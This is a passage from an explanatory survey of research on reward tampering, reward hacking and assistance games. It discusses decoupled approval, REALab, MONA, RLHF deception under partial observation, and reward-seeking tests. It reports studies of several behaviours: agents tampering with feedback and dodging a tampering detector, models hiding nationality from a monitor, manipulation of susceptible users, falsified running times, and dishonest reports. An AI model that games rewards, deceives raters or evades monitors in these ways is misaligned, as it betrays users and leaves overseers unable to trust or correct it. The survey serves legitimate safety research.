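This happens because the policy changes during training. While it favours the button, the agent presses more often and also asks about pressing more often. Over the whole of training, questions about pressing therefore coincide with the extra 10 points more often than questions about helping do, even though the action and the query are drawn independently at each step. Making each update larger in proportion to how improbable its query was corrects for this. Again assuming a uniform offset, Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the difference between two actions' estimated values converges to the difference in their true approval.

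They ran each version 100 times from random starting values. In 98% of its runs, the corrected learner preferred helping for more than 80% of the steps. The decoupled policy-gradient agent did so in 95% of its runs and the uncorrected learner in 15%. Without decoupling, it never happened. The corrected and uncorrected learners had the same feedback function, so analyzing the feedback alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

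### A button that raises only its own rating

Suppose the 10 points appear only in answers about pressing the button. Questions about helping then always bring 1 point, while questions about pressing bring 10p on average, so pressing scores higher once p exceeds 0.1. A policy-gradient agent above that threshold will press more, which raises 10p further, until it presses all the time. An agent below the threshold will press less and less. With a bonus of B points, the threshold is 1/B, so a bonus of 1000 is enough to reinforce pressing once the agent presses in more than one step in a thousand.

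In practice, an assistant might convince its user that it should be more persuasive. This would raise the user's approval of persuasion without changing their opinion about booking flights.

Uesato and colleagues call these self-aggrandizing actions, and concede that the uniform offset is too strong an assumption for many real-world settings. They suspect that a guarantee might still hold if the agent were unlikely enough to choose such actions at every step, but they leave the proof to later work. The button example supports this, but how unlikely is enough depends on how large the corruption can be, so a designer who doesn't know that limit can't say what probability is safe.

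### Apples and movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to test agents that can interfere with their feedback. Ordinary simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent can't alter. REALab stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. The program writes each new value by moving one block, so an agent that displaces that block spoils only a single reading. The other block is meant to stay still, so displacing it spoils every later reading.

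In the main test, called Unlock Door, the agent has a fixed time to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

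A simulated supervisor, not a human, gave the approval in this experiment. The researchers first trained an agent that received the true rewards directly, then used its estimate of each action's long-run value, minus the average over all actions, as the approval signal for the other agents. This signal included no deliberate penalty for tampering. The results are averages over two training runs for each agent, measured over 5000 episodes after training. Return means the total true reward in an episode.

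| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

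The effect of decoupling is easiest to isolate because each approval agent differs from its decoupled counterpart only in which action it asks about (the Q-learner also needs the correction). Decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6% in one pair and from 26% to 12% in the other. Tampering rates for these agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the reductions are probably real, though two runs are very few. The policy-gradient agent's return rose from 13.4 to 13.7, which is too small a change to be meaningful.

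Most of the improvement came earlier, in the step from standard training to myopic approval, which reduced tampering among the Q-learners from 78% to 26%. Myopia can't explain the whole drop, because the approval agents also had a much better teacher, a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. But their behaviour suggests that myopia helped, since they collected apples as intended and tampered only when their route happened to bring them to a block. A myopic agent has no reason to look for opportunities to tamper, and decoupling also removes its reason to use any it comes across.

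The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is presumably how often an agent in this world knocks them over by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate, but decoupled Q-learning didn't, perhaps because the correction works less well with a neural network than with a table of values.

The tampering detector shows what can go wrong with penalties. It was a network that caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. The agent that trained against it eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. In 46% of its episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector. (The increase from 78% to 84% is not meaningful, since the standard agents varied by 20 points between runs.)

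Two further experiments help show when decoupling is useful. In 1000 small, randomly generated decision problems with large corruptions, policy gradient achieved at least 80% of the supervisor's own return in every problem with decoupling, but in only 35% of them without it. In Seek-Avoid, a second apple-gathering task, the simulated supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, and approval agents without decoupling tampered in about 1% of episodes, so decoupling was unnecessary in that task.

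The cancellation also depends on the kind of feedback the blocks carry. A constant offset doesn't affect learning from ratings, because only the differences between ratings matter. But when the researchers used the blocks to transmit a demonstrator's chosen action, encoded as a number, an offset changed it into a different action. One agent that learned by imitation earned about half its usual return, and another earned about a quarter.

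### What the supervisor has to foresee

This protection requires the supervisor to do the planning. An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out from later rewards whether an early action was good, but a myopic agent relies on the supervisor to know this in advance. The theory assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough for approval at each step to lead to the highest long-run reward. The experiment met that condition artificially. Decoupling also makes rating harder, because people have to rate actions that the agent does not take and so never see what would have followed.

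Decoupled approval would also require a large number of ratings. Most agents in the Unlock Door test trained for roughly 100 million steps, though Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

Supervisors would find it easier to judge large actions than small ones. Most people could say whether a robot should go to the kitchen, but few could say whether it should turn one motor by two degrees. However, a large action like going to the kitchen involves a long sequence of movements, which might tamper with the feedback before the action is over. Myopia does not prevent this, so the designs that are easiest for supervisors also depend most on decoupling.

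### Myopic training of language models

*MONA*, from Google DeepMind, applies the myopic half of the idea to language models but leaves out the decoupling. Approval is for the action the agent takes, so the agent can still gain by making that action look better than it is. The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, which means using a strategy that needs at least two steps to get undeserved reward.

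The researchers tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, using two-step tasks. The myopic and ordinary agents received identical rewards, but the reward for the second step reinforced the first step only in ordinary training.

In one task the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Over ten runs, ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them but did badly on hidden tests. The myopic models scored lower in training but higher on the hidden tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, which they admit may have affected what it learned.

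In the other task, the model was supposed to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time, so the model could decide far more accurately if it hid the nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor noticing.

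With ordinary training, the models learned to use nationality while giving the monitor almost nothing to penalize, and they exceeded the best score possible without that information. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. In one case, the rewrite of a teacher's application described her finances favourably when she was Welsh, but dwelt on how little money she had left when she was English. The myopic models scored about as high as possible without knowing nationality, and changing it did not affect their decisions. Each result comes from five runs. The researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the pattern stayed the same, so the monitor evidently had little effect on it.

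### Approval that depends on results

A supervisor who can't foresee the consequences of an action might prefer to see them before approving it. *MONA* tested a version of this on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each rewritten application, and the quality of that decision served as approval for the rewrite. The hacking came back because the model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to the tone.

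The paper describes this arrangement as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The arrangement removes any reason for the agent to coordinate with its future self, but the rating still passes through a process that the agent's text can influence. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on how it turned out.

They arrange the ways an overseer could judge actions on a scale. At the safe end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent takes it. Further along, the overseer consults a prediction market, whose traders might notice a hidden code and bet on its success without mentioning it. At the far end, the overseer rewards the agent based on the real outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.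 Moving toward that end lets the agent use more strategies, good and bad, that the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

Liang and colleagues (2025) argue for moving in the opposite direction from MONA. They show raters the simulated consequences of an answer, so that a model gains less by telling people what they want to hear. The disagreement is partly about whether flattery or multi-step reward hacking is worse. A model can flatter in a single step, so myopia doesn't prevent it, but the MONA researchers would rather address flattery by other means than let outcomes influence approval again.

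Their third experiment, on a grid, shows the effect of poor foresight. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera can score with two boxes. With accurate approval, a fully myopic agent did the job properly, while agents that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, which also makes it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without blocking the camera, but in a real task nobody would know which horizon that was.

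Myopic training can still produce an agent that is better than its teacher. If the approval for each action equals the long-run value an expert would achieve after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state, because it picks the action that leads to the best result when the expert takes over afterward. If the approval came from a perfect planner, the agent would be optimal. But it will probably not learn a brilliant move that no overseer can appreciate, like move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players. The method also does not guarantee safety, since a first step that earns approval for innocent reasons may happen to set up a hack. In January 2025 the researchers thought that the systems of the time did not need the method, and recommended trying better monitoring first.

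They left open how much an overseer can learn from outcomes before the protection disappears. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this question by reproducing the grid experiment and extending it to learned approval. It tests how to construct the approval signal in a small artificial world, and its results would need to be checked on language models before anyone relied on them there.

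## Whether incentives predict what trained language models do

Most of the guarantees so far concern ideal agents, which pursue whatever objective they are given. But nobody writes a language model's objective into it directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs earn good ratings, and we have to test the resulting model to find out what it pursues, if anything.

Everitt and colleagues address only outer alignment (whether training rewards the right thing), not inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues what training rewards). They also don't say what kind of agent would act on an instrumental goal. Such an agent might need advanced causal reasoning, or it might exploit an opportunity without understanding it.

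Uesato and colleagues come a step closer to trained systems by analyzing the learning algorithm instead of the objective. Practical systems often combine several loss functions and optimizers, so it can be hard to tell from the code what they maximize, if anything. The two decoupled Q-learners in the button problem, for example, received the same feedback and usually learned opposite preferences. The paper therefore defines incentives by what an algorithm does to a policy:

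- An algorithm has *aligned convergence incentives* if its policies converge to one that always takes the action the supervisor most approves of.
- It has *aligned update incentives* if its average update never lowers the expected approval in any state.

Neither definition refers to what the agent wants. Uesato and colleagues leave open how a trained model generalizes, including whether it might still tamper after good checks prevented it from doing so during training.

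### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people wrongly assume a trained agent will want reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at that moment, so training strengthens its tendency to notice trash and put it away. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no history of acting to get it pressed. It may even avoid pressing the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning up.

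This robot resembles the TI-considering agent, which protects its present goals. In Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

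Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He later limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's reply that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. For example, an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is a reward optimizer by design.

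Turner originally argued that an agent would develop other values before it could think about reward. Language models also weaken this argument, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. Turner accepts this in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

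If Turner is right, this matters more for current-reward-function optimization than for decoupled approval. Current-reward-function optimization changes how an agent scores its plans, so it doesn't apply to a model that never scores plans by reward. Decoupled approval changes which actions training strengthens, and its proof holds regardless of the agent's goals. But a model that doesn't pursue reward can still learn to mislead people if misleading answers earned higher ratings in training.

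### Gaming, influence and tampering

People often use "reward hacking" for behaviours that need different remedies. A model that writes code to pass the tests without solving the problem is exploiting a flawed reward, even though the tests work as designed. If it convinces a rater that a wrong answer is right, it is influencing the person who gives feedback. If it changes the program that calculates its score, it is altering the reward process.

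| Behaviour | Designs that aim to prevent it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| gaming a flawed reward | none of the designs against tampering; MONA addresses hacks that take several steps | hacks that take one step |
| influencing the person who gives feedback | direct and counterfactual learning, decoupled approval, path-specific objectives | answers that mislead the rater about their own quality |
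| altering the reward process | current-reward-function optimization and decoupled approval; belief-based rewards for false inputs | tampering by a model that doesn't pursue the objective the designers analyzed |

These categories overlap. Everitt and colleagues count feeding a reward function false information as both tampering and a kind of gaming. Hiding a failure from a human rater is similar, because the rater's values and the scoring program stay the same but the rater judges from incomplete information.

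### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case mathematically. In its main example, an assistant can install software normally, install it with error messages hidden, or skip it, and the rater sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

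To see how this goes wrong, suppose that installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure that the rater can see is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 50% chance that it skipped the installation, so the rater values the outcome at ½ × (−6) + ½ × 0 = −3.

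| Plan | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| install normally | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| install with errors hidden | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−6) = 0 | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−3) = 1.5 |
| skip | 0 | −3 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors, although installing normally is better. With these numbers, normal installation looks better to the rater only if they are more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

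In general, let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and let O(s) be what the rater sees of it. The rater forms a belief B about what happened, so s appears to be worth

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

Raters compare pairs of outcomes and are more likely to choose the one that seems better, especially when the difference is large. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given course of events always looks the same to the rater, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons produces the policy with the highest average G_obs, not the highest average G.

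They define two errors. The overestimation error E⁺ is how far G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is how far G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average E⁺ than a reference policy and looks better to the rater. In the example, the average E⁺ is 1.5 for hiding errors and 0 for normal installation.

The other failure is *overjustification*, where the agent reduces how much the rater underestimates it but does worse at the task. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's. In their software example, the assistant tries to prove it did the work by filling the log with details the user doesn't want.

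By Theorem 4.5, at least one of these failures must occur if RLHF selects a policy worse than the best one. This follows from G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its average value of E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher average E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average E⁻, which is overjustification. The theorem concerns what training rewards, so it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

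Correcting for what the rater can't see does not always work, even if the designer knows exactly what the rater believes. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden, so the designer can't tell from the ratings whether the user minds the difference. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four. The corrected method chose the right one in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. The tests did not involve a language model, and the designer has to specify the rater's beliefs, which would be hard to do for real people.

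### Language models that learned to mislead people

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar effect with real raters. They compared language models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and gave people about three to ten minutes to judge each answer. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but not at getting the answers right. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programming problems.

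The raters were short of time, so these figures don't show how often careful experts would be fooled. The experiment also doesn't show that the models were trying to persuade anyone, since RLHF could have strengthened a convincing style without giving the models any goal involving the raters. Either way, wrong answers became more convincing, as the incentive analysis predicted.

Decoupled approval would probably not help here, because a persuasive wrong answer mainly raises its own rating, as do the self-aggrandizing actions that the method's guarantee doesn't cover. Myopia would probably not help either, because a single answer is enough to mislead the rater.

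In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as giving personal advice and booking travel. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who would reward them for it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and target them while treating others properly, so an average over all users could easily miss the manipulation.

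They also added safety training and used other models to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. The users were language models, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them susceptible to manipulation. The study therefore shows that training can find and exploit such a weakness, but not how common it is among real people. The study's scenario is close to that of Uesato and colleagues' automated assistant, which learns to make its users easier to please.

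### From gaming to tampering

The best-known early test of tampering in language models is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained a model on tasks where it could game its reward in increasingly serious ways, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear. In a new setting where the model could alter its own reward process, it did so in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to game the earlier tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

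Turner takes the low rate as evidence for his view, since the model almost never changed a plainly broken reward function. But the researchers did not train the model in the final setting, so the test measured only whether gaming generalized to tampering. If tampering earns a model more reward during training, training can strengthen the behaviour even if the model's reasoning never involves reward. Throughout training, the ordinary agents in REALab could earn reward by tampering, and they tampered in most episodes.

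In his 2025 post, Turner argues that the reward hacking people have since observed is almost entirely gaming, such as writing expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. A reader of the post partly disagreed, saying that OpenAI's o3 model seems to aim to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. That sense includes interfering with tests in ways that training never specifically rewarded. The reader doubted that o3 would take over its own reward signal if it could, but thought a stronger tendency of this kind would make reinforcement learning unsafe for similar reasons.

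Another reader mentioned a model that was supposed to make a program faster and instead falsified the measured running time. This is tampering if the timer counts as part of the reward process, and gaming if the timer is just one of the things the task measures. The designer has to decide which it is, as with the weight tiles on the rocks-and-diamonds grid.

### Testing what a model believes will earn reward

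We can't reliably tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it is trying to earn reward, since a model that cares about the user may behave the same way. Its written reasoning is also weak evidence, because a sentence like "To get a higher reward, I should do X" may only be a loose way of talking about doing well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing what a model believes. The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. The grader may be a program or model that scores answers. In one example, a partly trained model was asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

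The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), calls the method contrastive synthetic document finetuning. It uses two ways of writing the same repeated operation in Python, known as for-loops and list comprehensions:

1. Train one copy of the model on invented documents which state that graders reward list comprehensions, while another authority prefers for-loops.
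2. Train a second copy on documents that state the reverse.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate of list comprehensions from the first's.

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the "grader gap" is 60 points. A negative gap would mean that the model follows the other authority's preference. The conflict between the two preferences matters because a model told only the grader's preference might treat it as the user's preference too.

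Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Besides the grader, the authorities were the user, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation. The grader gap tended to grow during training while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small, so training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

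The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without that tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A model might therefore score well on such a test only because it expected graders to reward honesty.

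The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already partly knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. The trained version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which agreed with Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the test correctly identified which authority each model favoured.

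This is stronger evidence than a model's own reasoning, but the main results come from one training run, and the invented documents may affect a model in ways that ordinary experience would not. The test also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

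The study also does not settle Turner's prediction. His criteria require a model to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, as a result of ordinary training, and to try to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 versions acted on beliefs about a grader but did not have to interfere with it. The results do undermine the broader hope that models trained by reinforcement learning will pay little attention to reward.

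Anthropic has reported related signs in two other models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. It also reported that Fable 5 increasingly keeps track of whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and that this can affect its behavior. Neither finding directly measures reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards.

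Reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering its reward, while a reward-seeker behaves well whenever it believes good behaviour will be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that punishing bad behaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward, and leave its preference for reward intact. The designs against tampering face the same problem. Even if an objective gives no advantage for tampering, a reward-seeking model might tamper if it mistakenly believed that doing so would earn reward.

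## Assistance games and the claim that they remove the incentive to deceive

RLHF scores a model by what people think of its answers, so a wrong answer that convinces a rater scores as high as a right one. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the person actually wants. The assistant can't observe this directly and has to infer it from the person's behaviour. Supporters of assistance games argue that such an assistant has no incentive to deceive anyone.

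### The rules of the game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from an older method in which a robot watches a person and infers the reward function that best explains what the person does. The paper describes two problems with this method. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee should want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible isn't teaching the robot very well. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps, showed it where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if its first attempts were bad.

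Their solution is a game between a human and a robot, which later papers call the assistant:

1. A random draw from a prior P₀ determines the starting state and the goal θ. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ.
2. Both players see the current state s. The human takes an action a^H and the assistant takes an action a^R.
3. Both earn the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and see each other's actions.
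4. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), and play continues from step 2 with the same θ.

Each player tries to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The assistant bases its choices on the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot, even if doing so slightly lowers the reward from the human's own step. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. In this case θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the human ignored the robot, they would make two paperclips. A robot that expected this would conclude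 that θ is above one half and make 90 more paperclips, for a total of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.04 in the first step and gains 3.2 in the second.

### Treating the human as part of the environment

Finding the best pair of policies for two players with different information is usually extremely hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is easier here, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. A single planner can solve the game as a problem with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, where S is the set of world states and Θ the set of goals. At least one best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ.

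This solution assumes that the players can agree on a plan before the human sees the goal, which people and their assistants can't normally do. Alternatively, the designer can fix a human model, π_H(a^H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action given the state s and goal θ, and look for the assistant policy that does best with this human. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in a world it can't fully see. The human becomes part of the assistant's world, and the goal θ is the hidden part.

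The assistant's next observation consists of the human's action and the new state. If the goal is θ, its probability is

π_H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R).

Fixing the human's policy simplifies the problem, but the human no longer adapts to the assistant. Any teaching by the human has to be built into the human model from the start, whereas in the original game it results from the shared reward.

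### The argument against deception

The first fault Laidlaw and colleagues list in RLHF is that it creates an incentive to deceive annotators. They argue that assistance games remove this incentive because "the assistant's performance depends on the true latent reward function, rather than human feedback". If a house is missing a wall, the assistant gets no reward for that wall, even if the person believes the house is finished.

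Misleading the human may also spoil the evidence that the assistant needs to do well, because the human's behaviour is its only evidence about θ. Laidlaw and colleagues say that the assistant instead has an incentive to interact with the user and reduce its uncertainty, for example by asking clarifying questions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote both papers, argued in 2019 that assistance games could be the basis for keeping superintelligent AI under control, as Laidlaw and colleagues note.

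The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives a related argument in the discussion of a forum post, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* He considers a system in which an estimator uses a fixed rule to infer what people want, and a controller chooses actions that score well on the inferred goal. The controller may use information the estimator lacks to mislead it into inferring a goal that is easy to satisfy. A single Bayesian agent can't mislead itself this way, because it takes whatever it knows about its own influence into account when it interprets the evidence. Shah says that assistance games produce a single Bayesian agent, since they train the system to maximize expected reward under the prior.

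Shah claims that an optimal policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning process, as judged by the game's own prior. He doesn't claim that writing down an assistance game makes a system safe. A bad prior or a bad update rule can still lead to bad behaviour.

### Why the assistant can't rig the goal

Shah's claim follows from the definitions in the career-advice paper. By Definition 2, a learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines the reward function and the agent uses its history only to work out which environment it is in. With a fixed human model, each goal θ corresponds to an environment μ_θ, whose observation probabilities are the product given above. The rule η assigns μ_θ the reward function R_θ, which sums the discounted rewards for θ over a complete history.

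After a history h, the assistant's belief about the goal is, by Bayes's rule,

P(θ | h) = P₀(θ) · Π_t π_H(a^H_t | s_t, θ) / Σ_θ′ P₀(θ′) · Π_t π_H(a^H_t | s_t, θ′),

where P₀(θ) is the prior given the starting state. Two factors are missing from this formula because they cancel. The transition probabilities T are the same for every goal. So are the probabilities with which the assistant chose its own actions, because it can't see θ. Two assistants with different policies that happen to reach the same history therefore have the same belief.

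This belief is also the output of the learning process, so

P(R_θ | h, ρ) = P(θ | h) = Σ_μ P(R_θ | μ, η) · P(μ | h),

which is exactly what Definition 2 requires. (If the human would behave identically under two goals, those goals share an environment, and η divides its probability between them in proportion to the prior.)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, so the average belief can't depend on the assistant's policy π:

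Σ_h P(h | π) · P(θ | h) = P₀(θ).

The proof depends on the random draw happening before the assistant acts. Shah makes the same condition explicit in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* What the human wants may change between episodes but not within one. The human must also know θ, and the forum post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* argues that the apparent immunity to bias disappears if they don't. The proof also covers only a single assistant. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* points out that when there are several, one may have an incentive to manipulate people to change what another learns.

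### Persuasion with two possible goals

Suppose a person wants either a tower or a wall, with equal probability. A tower is worth 4 if the person wants a tower, a wall is worth 1 if the person wants a wall, and the wrong structure is worth nothing. The person names one of the two, and 90% of the time it is the one they want. The assistant then builds something.

The assistant's probability for the tower rises to 0.9 if it hears "tower" and falls to 0.1 if it hears "wall". Each answer comes half the time, so the average is 0.5, the same as the starting probability.

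Suppose the assistant can talk up towers before the person answers. After a mild push, someone who wants a tower says "tower" 99% of the time, but someone who wants a wall says it 60% of the time. After a strong push, everyone says "tower". The table compares an assistant in an assistance game with one that gets full reward for building whatever the person names.

| Before the answer | Probability of tower after hearing "tower" / "wall" | Average probability | Expected reward in the assistance game | Expected reward for building what the person names |
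|---|---|---|---|---|
| no push | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| mild push | 0.62 / 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 3.385 |
| strong push | 0.50 / never hears it | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The assistant that relies on what the person says gains 1.5 from a strong push. In the assistance game, the assistant loses 0.25 from the same push, because it knows that everybody now says "tower". The word therefore gives it no information, and it has to guess.

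The same word therefore justifies different beliefs, depending on how the person came to say it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The robot's change in belief depends on the human's whole policy, not only on the action the robot observes.

Persuasion can't help the assistant in this example, but it doesn't always hurt it either. If the tower were worth more than 9, the assistant would build one even after hearing "wall" from someone it hadn't influenced, because a 10% chance of the tower would be worth more than a 90% chance of the wall. The assistant would then lose nothing by making the person's answer uninformative, because it would ignore the answer anyway, although this is the best policy according to its prior.

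All of this requires the assistant to know how its persuasion affects the answer. If it mistakenly treated the answer as honest, the calculation would be different.

### What Claim 4 adds

Unriggability concerns only the average belief, and leaves open what else the assistant might want from the person. Everitt and colleagues address this with their causal diagrams. They count the original assistance game as a form of direct learning, like the agent that went straight to the user on the rocks-and-diamonds grid. According to their Claim 4 in the tampering paper, the only instrumental goal that a direct learner may have for the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The claim has three assumptions:

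- The user's data don't affect the state of the world, except through what the agent does with them.
- The data carry no information about how the world will develop, because the intended reward function doesn't itself affect the world.
- The reward doesn't depend on the data.

If the first and third assumptions hold, every path from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions. The data can therefore benefit the agent only by informing those actions. The second assumption ensures that this information can only be about the intended reward function.

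The tower example meets all three assumptions because the person's answer serves only to communicate, but many assistance games don't meet them. In the general definition, the human's action a^H appears in both the transition rule and the reward, so the human's behaviour is both evidence about the goal and part of the work. An assistant might then gain by changing what the human does, even if it learns nothing by doing so. For example, it could start on the nearest wall so that the human goes to work on the roof.

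This doesn't contradict the proof that the learning is uninfluenceable. Definition 2 covers every assistance game with a fixed human model, but it only rules out the assistant influencing which goal it learns. Claim 4 rules out more kinds of influence, but it applies only if the human's actions have no effects of their own. So calling an assistance game "direct learning" isn't enough to show that Claim 4 holds for it.

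### Building houses in Minecraft

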